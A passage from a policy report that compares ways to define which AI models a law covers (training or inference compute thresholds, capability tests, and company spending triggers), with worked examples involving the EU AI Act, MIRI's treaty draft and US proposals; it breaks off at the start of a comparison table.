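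The Commission can still designate the model, but the best evidence for doing so would come from tests that only providers of covered models must run. The AI Office could do its own testing, and the European Commission says the office has invited bids for technical help that includes evaluating the safety of AI agents. This help may reduce the problem if the testers also examine models below the threshold.

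Stricter duties could widen the gap by giving developers another reason to stay under the threshold. In a hypothetical example from *Beyond Training* (2026), repeated sampling and longer reasoning cut the training compute needed for an ability from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP. A developer trying to avoid the Code would need a much smaller reduction.

Lowering the threshold would bring more of these models under the Code, but it would also impose weeks of testing and outside evaluation on many more companies. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might exceed 10^25 FLOP within a few years, many of them no longer among the most advanced. They urged the Commission to update the threshold, make it easier for providers to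 contest their classification, and explore thresholds based on capability.

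## Proposals to count inference compute in the trigger

The Code of Practice applies only to models the AI Act covers. To bring in a model trained just under 10^25 FLOP, legislators would have to change the trigger. They could lower the training threshold, add a lower threshold for models trained to reason at length, or count inference compute. A lower threshold for all models is easy to apply but covers many more models, and a separate threshold for reasoning models is hard to define. Counting inference compute mostly fails, because one person's dangerous task uses a tiny amount of compute compared with training, and the task can look like ordinary business use.

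### Lowering the training threshold

If legislators knew how much capability users could add after training, they could set a lower threshold in advance to allow for it. Villalobos and Atkinson estimate that, for most language tasks, long reasoning can substitute for about a tenfold increase in training compute. On that estimate, a law aimed at models that perform like one trained with 10^25 FLOP would need a threshold of 10^24 FLOP, which would cover the example model, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. For tasks that involve step-by-step reasoning, the estimate is about a hundredfold, so the threshold would be 10^23 FLOP, which would also cover gpt-oss-20b.

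The drawback is that the trigger would cover many developers. At Heim and Koessler's prices, a 10^24 run costs about $700,000 and a 10^23 run about $70,000, which many universities and start-ups can afford.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Ruiloba Portilla did his study, has proposed limits of this size for a different purpose. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would stop AI development from advancing towards systems that far exceed human abilities. It has three thresholds:

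| Training compute | What it applies to | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10^22 FLOP | Any training run | Report in advance, obtain approval, accept monitoring |
| Above 10^23 FLOP | Further training of an existing model | Banned |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Any training run | Banned |

MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) gives the same figures. The 10^22 threshold is most like the triggers in the laws covered so far, but its consequences are much heavier. The developer must hand over all its training code and give supervised access to its data, and American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run in person.

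MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* gives two reasons for these low numbers. Nobody knows how much training compute would produce a dangerous system, so the team chose a cautious figure. The team also expected the treaty to take one to two years to come into force, and better algorithms to cut the compute needed for a given level of capability about threefold a year in that time, possibly much faster. The margin for algorithms is therefore about three- to ninefold. The paper mentions inference only in a list of the weaknesses of FLOP thresholds, not as a reason for the low numbers.

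The two allowances would have to be multiplied. After two years of progress at that rate, a 10^24 run would be equivalent to 9 × 10^24 FLOP today. If long reasoning were worth another factor of ten, the resulting model would perform like one trained today with 9 × 10^25 FLOP that answers without long reasoning. This calculation is rough because the gains from better algorithms and longer reasoning may partly overlap, but it leaves much less room than a limit of 10^24 seems to. Ruiloba Portilla thinks MIRI's thresholds should take inference gains into account but does not specify by how much.

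The draft also leaves inference on existing models almost unrestricted. It defines a training run as a process that optimises a model's parameters, and its definition of the methods used to create frontier models excludes prompting. People could keep using models trained before the treaty, including those above 10^24 FLOP. They could also have up to 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. MIRI chose that limit because 16 chips would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24.

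In the same week, those chips could in principle generate 50 billion tokens with the example model, enough for 500,000 tasks of 100,000 tokens each. The real number would be lower, because generating text usually uses chips less efficiently than training. Scher and colleagues accept this gap because they want to stop training before a dangerous model exists. If such a model already existed, they say, governments would have to control inference too, with more invasive measures. They add that a technique that made much better use of inference could undermine the treaty with little warning.

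Other treaty proposals don't settle how large the margin should be. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP and notes disagreement over whether to count inference. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which give figures. Their bans on training start at thresholds from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Some also limit further training or the speed of a chip cluster, but the comparison has no category for inference compute.

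### A lower threshold for reasoning models

Ord describes a narrower change, in which the law would cover any model pretrained with more than 10^26 FLOP, plus models above a lower threshold, such as 10^24, if their developers had trained them further for heavy use of inference. He argues for adjusting the thresholds because some products that technically fall below them may already be as capable as models above them. For example, he thinks OpenAI's deep research, a research tool based on o3, may perform better than a system pretrained with 10^26 FLOP.

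Under this rule, DeepSeek-V3, pretrained with about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, would not be covered as a plain chat model. DeepSeek-R1 would be covered, because DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to make the same underlying model reason at length. The example model would be covered only if its developer trained it in a similar way. Unlike a general threshold of 10^24 FLOP, this rule would exclude models that gain little from a larger token budget. Developers would still know before release whether their models were covered.

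Ord himself objects that the rule would be more complex and would blur the clear lines that make the current thresholds useful. Training for heavy inference is hard to define. A law could refer to reinforcement learning on long written reasoning, but that would miss models fine-tuned on reasoning that another model has written. It could set a minimum amount of further training, but OpenAI seems to have needed relatively little to produce o1. Or it could cover models whose scores rise when evaluators give them more tokens, but regulators would then have to test each model to determine whether the law requires testing it.

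The lower threshold could also make the higher one irrelevant. Developers now routinely train their models to reason and let users set the reasoning effort. If nearly every new model above 10^24 FLOP meets the condition for the lower threshold, the rule becomes in effect a single threshold of 10^24 FLOP.

It would still miss gains from scaffolds and repeated attempts, which don't depend on training a model to reason at length.

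The rule would also need to say who is responsible when one company pretrains a model and another trains it to reason. Epoch AI estimates that reinforcement learning for R1 took about 18 per cent as much compute as pretraining. A separate company doing that work would have stayed well below the EU's one-third limit for modifiers. Unless legislators also changed that limit, the new threshold would apply to a model that no company was responsible for.

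### Counting inference directly

The most direct proposal is to add inference compute to the total, counting either the compute used for one task or the compute used by all of the model's users. The example model uses about 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so its figures are easy to compare with the EU's threshold.

| Use of the example model | Tokens | FLOP | Compared with 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task with long reasoning | 10^5 | 2 × 10^16 | 500 million times smaller |
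| One task at the largest budget AISI tried | 10^8 | 2 × 10^19 | 500,000 times smaller |
| One task that reaches the threshold | 5 × 10^13 | 10^25 | Equal |
| A billion tasks with long reasoning | 10^14 | 2 × 10^25 | Twice as large |

A per-task limit at the scale of training would cover nobody, because nobody would use 10^25 FLOP on one task. A single copy of the model writing 100 tokens a second would need about 16,000 years. Many copies could do it faster, but the tokens would cost $110 million at the $2.20 per million that DeepSeek once charged for R1.

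A limit on total use would cover popular models. If the law added everyone's use to the example model's 9 × 10^24 FLOP of training, the model would pass the threshold after another 5 trillion tokens, which a hundred million people using 2,000 tokens a day would reach in 25 days. If only one criminal group used the same model, it would probably never reach the threshold. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites a ratio of about four units of inference compute to one of training. At that ratio, a total threshold of 10^25 would work like a training threshold of 2 × 10^24, and a much less popular model could use more training compute and stay outside the law.

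Popularity does matter for some risks, but the EU's designation criteria already include the number of users, which is simpler to count than FLOP.

The same paper suggests a compromise that it calls imperfect. Regulators would weight the logarithms of training compute and inference compute, then add them. Suppose inference has half the weight of training and a 500-token answer adds nothing to the score. Ten times more inference then counts as much as about three times more training. The example model would score the same as one trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP when it uses 500 tokens, 1.3 × 10^26 when it uses 100,000, and 1.3 × 10^27 when it uses 10 million.

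A formula that includes inference compute is closer to how capability grows, but the same model would be below the EU's threshold for one customer and above the American threshold for another. The formula also does not account for the point at which more inference stops helping. A weak model trained with 10^22 FLOP could match the score of one trained with 10^25 by spending 10^20 FLOP on a task, although no amount of inference is likely to make up that difference on a hard problem.

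### One clause and three users

A workable limit would have to be far below the scale of training. A legislator might try the following clause:

*A model is covered if any person, alone or acting with others, uses more than 10^21 FLOP to run it for one purpose within 30 days.*

With the example model, 10^21 FLOP is 5 billion tokens. That is too many for an ordinary individual but within reach of a determined group. Consider three users of the model:

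- A bank uses it in a customer chatbot that handles 5 million conversations a month, with 2,000 tokens in each.
- Someone downloads it, assuming it is open-weight, and runs 1,000 agents in parallel to look for software flaws, with 10 million tokens for each agent.
- The laboratory that made it runs 10,000 research agents internally, each using 10 million tokens a day.

| User | Tokens in 30 days | FLOP in 30 days | Above the limit? | Who can count them? |
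|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 10^10 | 2 × 10^21 | Yes | The bank and its supplier |
| Person with 1,000 agents | 10^10 | 2 × 10^21 | Yes | Only that person |
| Laboratory | 3 × 10^12 | 6 × 10^23 | Yes | The laboratory |

The bank and the person looking for software flaws use the same amount of compute. The clause covers the model because of the bank's chatbot, which answers questions about overdrafts, but no one would notice the search for flaws unless the person reported it.

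Changing "one purpose" to "one task" would exclude the bank, since each conversation uses only 4 × 10^14 FLOP. But the other user could then describe the agents as 1,000 separate tasks of 2 × 10^18 FLOP each, which is 1/500 of the limit. Lowering the limit to 10^18 FLOP would cover each agent, but also anyone whose programming assistant used more than 5 million tokens on a job.

The clause also has to assign the duties to someone. If they fall on the developer, an outside user can bring its model under the law by running enough inference, and a competitor could do this deliberately for $11,000 at $2.20 per million tokens. If they fall on the user, a bank using the model has to assess whether a model it didn't make could help someone build a weapon.

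Inference compute is easiest to count inside a laboratory, where one company controls the model, the chips and the logs, but this is also where outsiders know least. Ord reads the EU's threshold as requiring oversight only once a company puts a model on the EU market, which would let a laboratory use a powerful model internally without anyone else knowing. Legal scholars disagree about this, and *Beyond Training* cites an analysis that finds the AI Act covers internal use with only narrow exceptions.

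### What cloud companies could measure

A developer can't know before release how much inference its customers will use, so whoever runs the model, often a cloud company, would have to count it later.

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) sketches a system in which the law would count all the compute used to develop and deploy a model. Cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services would report to regulators when inference on a model passed a threshold set above its training compute, unless the user was authorised or trusted. Regulators could then investigate.

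For the example model, that threshold would be at least 9 × 10^24 FLOP, or 45 trillion tokens. The person with 1,000 agents would use about 4,500 times less. The threshold rises with training compute, so it would be lowest for the weakest models. A model trained with 10^22 FLOP would become reportable after one ten-thousandth as much inference as a model trained with 10^26 FLOP. Caputo concedes that the idea might fail if dangerous results don't take an unusual amount of compute.

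How well a cloud company could count inference compute depends on what it sells. When it offers a model as a service, it already counts tokens for billing. It could convert them into FLOP if it knew how many parameters the model uses, but developers of closed models often keep that number secret. When it rents out chips and the customer installs the model, the company can easily see only how many chips the customer used and for how long.

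The 1,000 agents would need about 1,100 hours on one H100 by the European Commission's figures, or about $1,400 at Heim and Koessler's prices. Generating text is less efficient than training, so the actual cost might be several times higher, but it would still be typical of an ordinary small business. Training the model, by contrast, occupies 10,000 chips for three weeks.

A customer could also keep its agents below the 5-billion limit by dividing the work among several companies, for example by using 2 billion tokens at each of five providers. Training is hard to split this way because the chips usually have to work closely together, but inference can run in many places at once. Ord therefore expects that rules requiring cloud companies to identify their customers will become less effective as inference becomes more important. *Beyond Training* adds that such rules were designed for a few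 large customers with long jobs, whereas inference arrives as a huge number of small requests, many of them sent by software.

*Beyond Training* rates 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting inference, and finds that 15 already have a commercial basis. The ratings are one researcher's judgement, though a second rater agreed exactly on five of the seven ratings checked. They also assume a cooperative company and a user of low to medium skill. None of the 20 is adequate against a state that runs the models itself and wants to avoid detection.

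Training compute is easier to measure than inference compute, but regulators can't yet verify it independently. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that existing thresholds rely on figures that companies report themselves. Scher and colleagues would begin by giving inspectors physical access to chips so they could tell whether the chips were training a model or running one. They think it could take another two to five years to develop chips that can be monitored remotely and securely. Even then, knowing that a chip is running a model would not show whether the model was serving a bank or searching for software flaws.

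When someone runs an open-weight model on private hardware, regulators have no cloud company to ask about compute use. Sixteen H100s could do the 1,000 agents' work in about three days at the same rate. A law could require owners of large clusters to keep records, but a size threshold low enough to cover 16 chips would be difficult to enforce. MIRI acknowledges that clusters of that size probably can't be monitored reliably.

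### Why a fixed limit would go out of date

Any FLOP limit on inference would also need frequent revision. An influential scaling study found the best model size for a given amount of training compute, and Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the ratio of actual model size to that size falls to about 0.58 times its previous value each year. Since FLOP per token depends on size, a model trained a year later with the same compute would use 42 per cent fewer FLOP per token. It might also need fewer tokens for the same result. The compute needed for dangerous tasks would therefore fall below a fixed limit over time.

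As inference gets cheaper, more harmless uses would pass a fixed FLOP limit. Ruiloba Portilla's estimate of how fast costs are falling can't be used directly to update the limit, because it combines cheaper computing, smaller models and changes in token use. A regulator would have to estimate how each of these affected the FLOP count, and might still have to choose between missing dangerous uses and covering ordinary ones.

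### The cost to privacy

A customer's monthly token total reveals little about what the customer is doing, so a cloud company couldn't use it to tell a bank from a person with 1,000 agents. The company would have to examine the requests or link accounts that seem to belong together. The bank's requests would contain its customers' financial information.

Caputo accepts that his system would be more intrusive than counting training runs, because it would require learning something about what people use the compute for. He would take this step if risks rise sharply, and warns that a government able to monitor AI use in detail could abuse that power. *Beyond Training* makes a similar point about the law, which is less developed than the monitoring technology. Monitoring individual requests affects everyone who uses the model, rather than the single company affected by monitoring a training run.

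These burdens might be acceptable for a few very large customers whom a provider already has to identify, but they are much harder to justify if providers would have to examine everyone's requests to find a few people running agents.

### Counting all the compute a developer uses

A more practical change is to count all the inference a developer uses while making a model, but not customers' use. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) recommend counting all the compute that goes into development, which they define to include preparing data, training, building scaffolds and testing. They would also count abandoned versions and the training of a parent model used for distillation.

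The EU's count includes the compute used to generate unpublished synthetic data but excludes the compute used to train the parent model and most research compute. The student model described earlier has an EU count of 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP. If the same company had trained its parent with 10^26 FLOP, counting the parent would raise the student's total to 1.03 × 10^26 FLOP, above both the European and American thresholds.

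Casper and colleagues would let developers leave out two kinds of compute. The first is compute used only to reduce risks to society, such as testing for national security threats, provided the developer could justify this to an auditor. The second is the compute behind free, open resources, because the amount is often impossible to find out and anyone can use those resources. If the developer had recently released such a resource itself, for example within the previous six months, regulators might still count it. This would stop a company from publishing a half-finished model to remove the model's compute from the total.

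Under the exception for free resources, a company could download a model that someone else trained with 10^26 operations, distil it and count only its own compute. But Casper and colleagues would count compute that a developer buys from others, and would let the developer estimate the amount if the seller didn't disclose it.

They also recommend separate thresholds for cost and compute, either of which would trigger the law. SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act required a frontier model to exceed both. A developer that replaced machine-generated data with expensive human-written data could reduce its FLOP count but might still exceed the cost threshold. Developers would have to produce itemised reports that auditors could check, and regulators would review the rules every few months.

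These principles would apply to much of the laboratory's internal use. Its 10,000 agents use 6 × 10^23 FLOP a month, or 7.2 × 10^24 a year. If they spent a year helping to build a successor to the example model, and training the successor took another 9 × 10^24, the total would be 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the EU's threshold. Part of that total could be disputed, because Casper and colleagues acknowledge that it is often unclear which model a piece of basic research belongs to. The laboratory would have the records needed to settle the dispute, and a regulator could ask for them without seeing any customer's requests.

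## Proposals to trigger on capability or on the company

Counting a developer's research compute, as Casper and colleagues recommend, would bring more models under the law, but no compute count can measure what a customer's scaffold adds after release. A law could instead apply based on what a model can do or which company makes it. A capability trigger measures what legislators care about, but the result depends heavily on how evaluators run the test, and the developer learns it only after building the model. A company trigger is easy to apply and covers a large laboratory's internal use of AI, but it misses small companies. The most workable designs use compute or spending to choose which models to examine, and capability tests to decide which of them need the heavier duties.

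### What a definition can measure

*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* (Institute for Law & AI, 2024) compares possible definitions based on technical inputs (such as training compute), the model's capabilities, the risk it poses, how well regulators understand it, or the setting in which people use it.

Training compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. The institute warns that a definition with several layers of proxies can drift from its purpose. A capability test removes one layer, so it stays accurate when better methods cut the compute a strong model needs. However, capability is much harder to measure than compute, and risk is harder to measure than capability.

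A definition based on regulators' understanding would work like American chemicals law, which restricts any substance that isn't on an official list of known ones. A model would leave the category once regulators knew what it could do. Scaffolds complicate this approach, because a familiar model can gain an unfamiliar ability when someone builds new software around it. The number of users shows how far a harm could spread, but the institute doesn't think deployment context alone can define a frontier model.

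Two American texts have used capability as a criterion. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which is no longer in force, defined a class of models by their skill at dangerous tasks such as designing weapons or hacking. The definition included models that "could be easily modified to exhibit" that skill, which might have covered some gains from scaffolds. But companies' reporting duties depended on an interim compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

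The other text is the version of California's SB 1047 that the state senate passed in May 2024. It covered any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and any model trained with enough compute that it "could reasonably be expected" to match a model trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2024. If better methods had let developers reach that performance with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold would in effect have fallen to that level. Developers could have made this forecast before training. But the clause referred to what training compute could achieve, so a third party's scaffold would probably not have affected it.

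After critics argued that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators replaced the bill's capability clause with the $100 million cost condition. The institute points out that this reversed the clause's effect, because the clause had extended coverage to models that were strong for their training compute, and the cost condition excluded models that were cheap for theirs.

### A definition that changes with the frontier

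*AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (Maldonado, August 2026) proposes that Congress have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests advanced models, define frontier models. CAISI would consult companies, base the definition on capabilities relevant to catastrophic harm, and update it regularly. Sexton also wants a federal law that lets officials designate models by capability, in coordination with CAISI.

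Maldonado mainly objects that the 10^26 FLOP threshold has no strong technical basis. No model on the market had reached it when the 2023 order adopted it. She cites Epoch AI projections that roughly 30 notable models will exceed it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Many of these would pose no catastrophic risk, but their developers would still need risk frameworks and have to meet reporting duties. She also objects that two equally capable models can face different rules.

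She wants the category to include the models that could cause catastrophic harm and also to stay small. Those aims can conflict. Suppose only five models can help a novice break into a power grid this year, and 60 can do it in two years. A definition that covers only the most capable models at any given time would drop most of the 60, even though each is as dangerous as the original five. A definition based on the dangerous ability would keep all 60, so the category would no longer be small. Choosing between these definitions is a political decision that CAISI couldn't settle by testing.

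Congress would also have to write the delegation carefully. Until the Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright* in 2024, American courts had to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous law. The institute cites a 2011 case in which a court accepted the Department of Energy's view that motors of up to 3 horsepower were "small electric motors". An agency making a similar argument now would be less likely to win unless Congress had clearly authorised it to define the term.

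The institute imagines a federal agency that uses a compute threshold for ten years and then adds a capability threshold, because a new kind of system needs little training compute. Companies could argue that Congress hadn't clearly approved such an important change. A law meant to let CAISI switch from compute to test scores should therefore say so explicitly.

Another problem is that American regulations normally take several months to several years to make, and White House review can add several more months. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 about six months after the benchmark came out, so a rule based on that benchmark and made through the normal process might have been out of date before it took effect. Congress could shorten the process or set deadlines.

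### Learning the result too late

If a law's coverage depends on a test of the finished model, a developer can't plan its compliance costs, and the result comes too late to prompt precautions during training.

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan favour regulating companies. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), they argue that dangerous tendencies are likely to emerge during training, when a model's abilities are hardest to measure and may not yet be settled.

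The best approach is a rebuttable presumption like the EU's. Compute determines whether a model is covered before training, and test results can later replace compute as the basis for that decision. A developer planning a run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP would protect the model from the start, and could stop being subject to the rules if the finished model turned out to be weak.

This doesn't help with a model that nobody expected to be strong. If the example model, with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, matched the leading models in its final tests, its developer would have trained it without any of the precautions. The law could at least give the developer a fixed period, such as 60 days, to meet the duties before release. Developers should also be able to foresee many of these cases, since they usually test partly trained versions.

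### Which score counts

A law that covered any model scoring at least 80 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 would cover GPT-6 Astra under one test setup but not under another. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent on the Provider Adapter, which keeps the model's reasoning between actions. Changing the reasoning effort wouldn't have changed this result, because every score on the Standard harness was below 80 per cent and every score on the adapter was above 96.

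A model's score also depends on how many attempts the test allows. By the formula for repeated sampling, a model with a 40 per cent chance on every task would score about 87 per cent if allowed four attempts at each. A law with a cut-off score but no rule on attempts would leave it unclear whether this model was covered.

Chance is a smaller problem for models near the threshold. A model that solves 78 per cent of such tasks on average would score 80 or more on a 100-task test over a third of the time. A regulator could use more tasks, or treat scores between 75 and 85 per cent as a reason for further testing.

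The law can prescribe how to elicit a model's capabilities. A regulator could publish a standard scaffold, a token budget and a number of attempts, let the developer also test with its own product, and use the higher score. Astra would be covered under that rule. The EU's Code of Practice already requires good elicitation from developers of covered models, but a trigger needs more precise instructions because the test result decides whether any duties apply.

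Prescribed tests are easier to compare but may miss the best scaffold, especially one designed for a single dangerous task. They can also be expensive. ARC Prize's two runs of Astra at maximum effort on one benchmark cost about $43,000. At Heim and Koessler's prices, that is 6 per cent of the compute cost of a 10^24 training run and about 60 per cent for a 10^23 run. A smaller model would be cheaper to test, but a law would need several benchmarks, so it would be unreasonable to require all of them from everyone who trains a model.

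### Tests that stop separating models

A cut-off of 80 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 would have covered no models in March 2026, when the best score was 0.5 per cent. If the next generation of models all score above 95 per cent, the same cut-off will cover every new model from the leading companies and no longer single out exceptional ones. A test can also be too hard to distinguish between models. On Epoch AI's 68 Erdős problems, four of the five models scored zero in the benchmark run, although they were probably not equally capable.

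The institute suggests that the statute describe a capability in general terms, such as finding and exploiting unknown software flaws, and that a regulation specify how to measure it. Regulators could then replace a test without asking the legislature to amend the law. They would need a reserve of unpublished tasks, and would have to run the old and new tests on some of the same models to set an equivalent cut-off for the new test.

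US export controls on supercomputers show why regulators need the power to replace the measure as well as the limit. In the 1990s, the rules defined a supercomputer by its theoretical operations per second. As ordinary computers became faster, the Clinton administration had to raise the limit repeatedly. Eventually the measure became obsolete, and the institute describes the controls as ineffective at best for several years.

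A regulator with the power to update a threshold may not use it. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that the European Commission hadn't committed to changing the 10^25 threshold, although experts and EU governments had urged it to.

### Developers who would rather not know

Under a capability trigger, a developer takes on legal duties if its tests show that a model has the capability, so it has a reason to test badly or not at all. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this one of the worst effects of such a trigger, because the public currently depends on developers to investigate their own models. A company might avoid testing a model with a large token budget if the result could bring the model under the law.

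To remove the benefit of not testing, a law could presume that any model above a modest compute threshold is covered until its developer submits results from the prescribed tests. A developer that skipped the tests would then have all the duties. Developers could still benefit from testing with little effort.

Independent testers can address half-hearted testing by developers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) distinguishes them from contractors hired by the developer. It recommends legal protection for researchers who test models in good faith, because companies' terms of service often prohibit such testing. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues add in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that auditors should be able to choose their own measures instead of checking those the company selected.

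Regulators can also do some of the testing themselves by downloading an open-weight model or buying access to a commercial one, then running the standard scaffold on it. They can't test a model that a company uses only internally unless the law gives them access.

### A scaffold that appears after release

Under a capability trigger, a model can be below the cut-off at release and above it six months later because someone else has published a better scaffold. The developer would then have new duties without having changed the model. If those duties applied immediately, the developer could be in breach before it knew the scaffold existed.

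A regulator can handle this by retesting models near the cut-off every six months, and sooner if someone publishes an important scaffold. It would designate any model that passed the cut-off and give the developer time to comply. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar system for audits, in which a finding lists the assumptions behind it and expires when they no longer hold. They think some findings could become misleading within days or weeks.

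To choose which models to retest, a regulator would need to know which ones people use. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* suggests that websites offering models for download, and companies running models for others, could publish usage reports on those models. This would be especially useful for open-weight models, since developers can't easily track their use.

The duties for an open-weight model would have to be ones its developer can still fulfil after release, such as testing it and warning others. To allow for scaffolds that criminals keep private, the regulator could set the cut-off below the level of concern, for example at 70 per cent when the level of concern is 80.

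Designation also needs written criteria, or it gives officials too much discretion. ARI, an American advocacy group, claims in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases of frontier models "based on unspecified criteria". If so, developers were in effect subject to a capability trigger whose definition they could not read.

### Covering the company

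Ball and Ramakrishnan want to avoid most of these questions by regulating the large companies that develop the most advanced AI. Their sample trigger covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on "covered artificial intelligence research and development" in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The phrase means work on general models whose express or foreseeable aim is to match or exceed typical human reasoning across many tasks.

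They offer the figure as an illustration. Legislators could choose another amount, count only spending on compute, or combine the two. A hybrid could cover any company that had trained at least one model with 10^26 FLOP, and then regulate the whole company.

The argument rests partly on a comparison between banks and drugs. A regulator can approve a drug as a product, because what the company does after making a pill rarely makes it more dangerous. A bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight by managing itself badly, so American law regulates the bank. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks, because developers constantly change their models, scaffolds and security, and a failure in one can spread to the others.

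They give three examples of risks that rules about individual models would miss. A company might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method. It might run hundreds of small models together, each below any compute threshold. Or it might use a model internally to trade on financial markets, where the danger depends partly on the company's other systems and staff.

A company trigger also avoids the question of when a change makes a model new. A covered company could report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities across all its models and systems, instead of publishing a report for each new model. It would also have to report important decisions between those dates. If it released a scaffold that made an old model much better at hacking, it would have to report the new capability whether or not the result legally counted as a new model.

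### What spending catches and misses

The laboratory in the previous section ran 10,000 research agents internally, using 6 × 10^23 FLOP a month. At Heim and Koessler's prices, that costs roughly $5 million a year, or several times more if the chips run less efficiently. Either figure is a tiny part of a $1 billion budget. A regulator wouldn't need to measure the agents' compute, because the company's total spending would bring it under the law. The law could then require the company to assess the risks of its agents.

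The trigger would also cover a large company's distilled models, private scaffolds and long reasoning, without needing a rule for counting them. A start-up with too little revenue for California's $500 million tier would be covered if it spent more than $1 billion on research.

A trigger based on company spending would not cover a small company that builds a scaffold around an open-weight model. If the company spent $5 million and produced a system as good as the leading ones at finding software flaws, its spending would still be only 1/200 of the threshold. The model's original developer might be covered because of its own spending, but it would not be responsible for a scaffold it has never seen. The trigger would also not have covered Land's ARC-AGI-2 system.

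A $1 billion trigger would exclude some developers that existing laws cover. At Heim and Koessler's prices, a company could pay for the computing in 14 training runs of 10^26 FLOP, or about 140 of 10^25, before reaching $1 billion. Staff and experiments would use up much of that money, but a company with one strong model could still stay well below the trigger. Lowering it to $100 million would help with this case but not with the $5 million scaffold.

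### Objections to a company trigger

A company might divide its research among subsidiaries. Three subsidiaries that spent $400 million each would all be below $1 billion, although the group spent $1.2 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that such a scheme would be obvious because there are so few leading AI developers. Their reply is convincing for subsidiaries but less so for independent companies that specialise, with one pretraining a model, another training it to reason and a third building the scaffold. These companies may have no common owner and may not be trying to evade the law.

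Spending is also harder to measure than it seems. A company may get discounted chips from an investor, or use the same staff and data centre for several products. SB 1047 avoided part of this problem by using average market prices for compute. A regulator could do the same, but it would also need rules for salaries, data and purchases of other companies. Accountants already deal with such questions, so they are easier to settle than how to count FLOP for a new training method.

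Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, prefer compute thresholds for now, combined with other measures. They argue that the special problems of advanced models come from the models and not from their creators, who vary considerably. A company could spend $1 billion on mediocre models and pose little risk. Ball and Ramakrishnan could answer that such a company can afford light duties, such as reporting, but this answer weakens as the duties become more expensive.

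Ball and Ramakrishnan consider the gap below the trigger a more serious objection than evasion. If dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the leaders, regulating a few rich companies won't be enough. They admit they have no very good answer for the remaining models. Restricting who can own or use them might threaten personal liberty and fail without international cooperation. They would instead invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, partly with advanced AI.

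The investment firm a16z also supports company-based rules, but for a different reason. It argues in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-Based Thresholds* that thresholds based on compute or training cost won't reliably protect small companies. The firm invests in start-ups, which would benefit from the change. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reports that the US executive branch is considering a self-regulatory organisation for AI. The organisation's rules would legally bind every frontier developer, with appeals to a supervising agency and then to the federal courts. Officials would still have to define "frontier developer", which is the same problem as choosing a trigger.

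### If capability stops following large training runs

Both compute triggers and company triggers work best when a few rich companies produce the most capable systems. Caputo explains that large pretraining runs made this a good assumption because they need so many resources that governments can see who is scaling up and roughly forecast what the next model will do. Regulators can then prepare and concentrate on the companies best able to bear the cost, leaving ordinary users alone.

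Caputo argued in early 2025 that this period was ending. If more of the progress comes from methods applied after pretraining, governments have less warning and forecast less accurately. To address this, Caputo's cloud-reporting system looks for unusual amounts of inference. Caputo also considers using training data as a trigger, grouping models by evaluation scores, and giving regulators more in-house expertise.

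This argument is also a problem for Ball and Ramakrishnan. Their trigger does not depend on the amount of compute in one model, but it relies on the assumption that the greatest risks arise in companies with very large budgets. If cheap scaffolds or long reasoning let small companies match the leaders, there would be more companies to regulate, and their average budget would be smaller.

The evidence so far favours keeping large companies as the main target, although a small company could still build a model that reaches a fixed level of danger. AISI found that newer models gain more from large token budgets, and the strongest ARC-AGI results came from models made by large companies. Researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind expect the most advanced capabilities to keep coming from the developers that spend most on compute.

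### Compute first, then capability

Compute and capability tests have complementary weaknesses, so several researchers, including Heim and Koessler, propose using them in sequence. Arnold and Bernardo recommend the same, and argue that training compute remains a useful first filter even when models reason for longer.

The design of the sequence determines which models it can add or remove. If a model must first pass 10^25 FLOP, the test can only release weak models from their duties, and the example model is never tested. If a model can enter through either compute or capability, as the wording of Article 51 allows in the EU, the example model can be covered, but only if someone notices that it is strong.

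A lower first threshold would make a regulator more likely to notice a capable model. A law could require anyone who trains a model with more than 10^24 FLOP to notify the regulator and submit results from a short test with a standard scaffold. Only models that scored well would need the full set of tests, and only those that then scored above the cut-off would have the expensive duties. The table compares this design with the three simpler ones, assuming that every capability test uses good tools and a large token budget.

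| Case | Compute above 10^25 | Capability test | Company spending above $1 billion | Compute above 10^24, then capability test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
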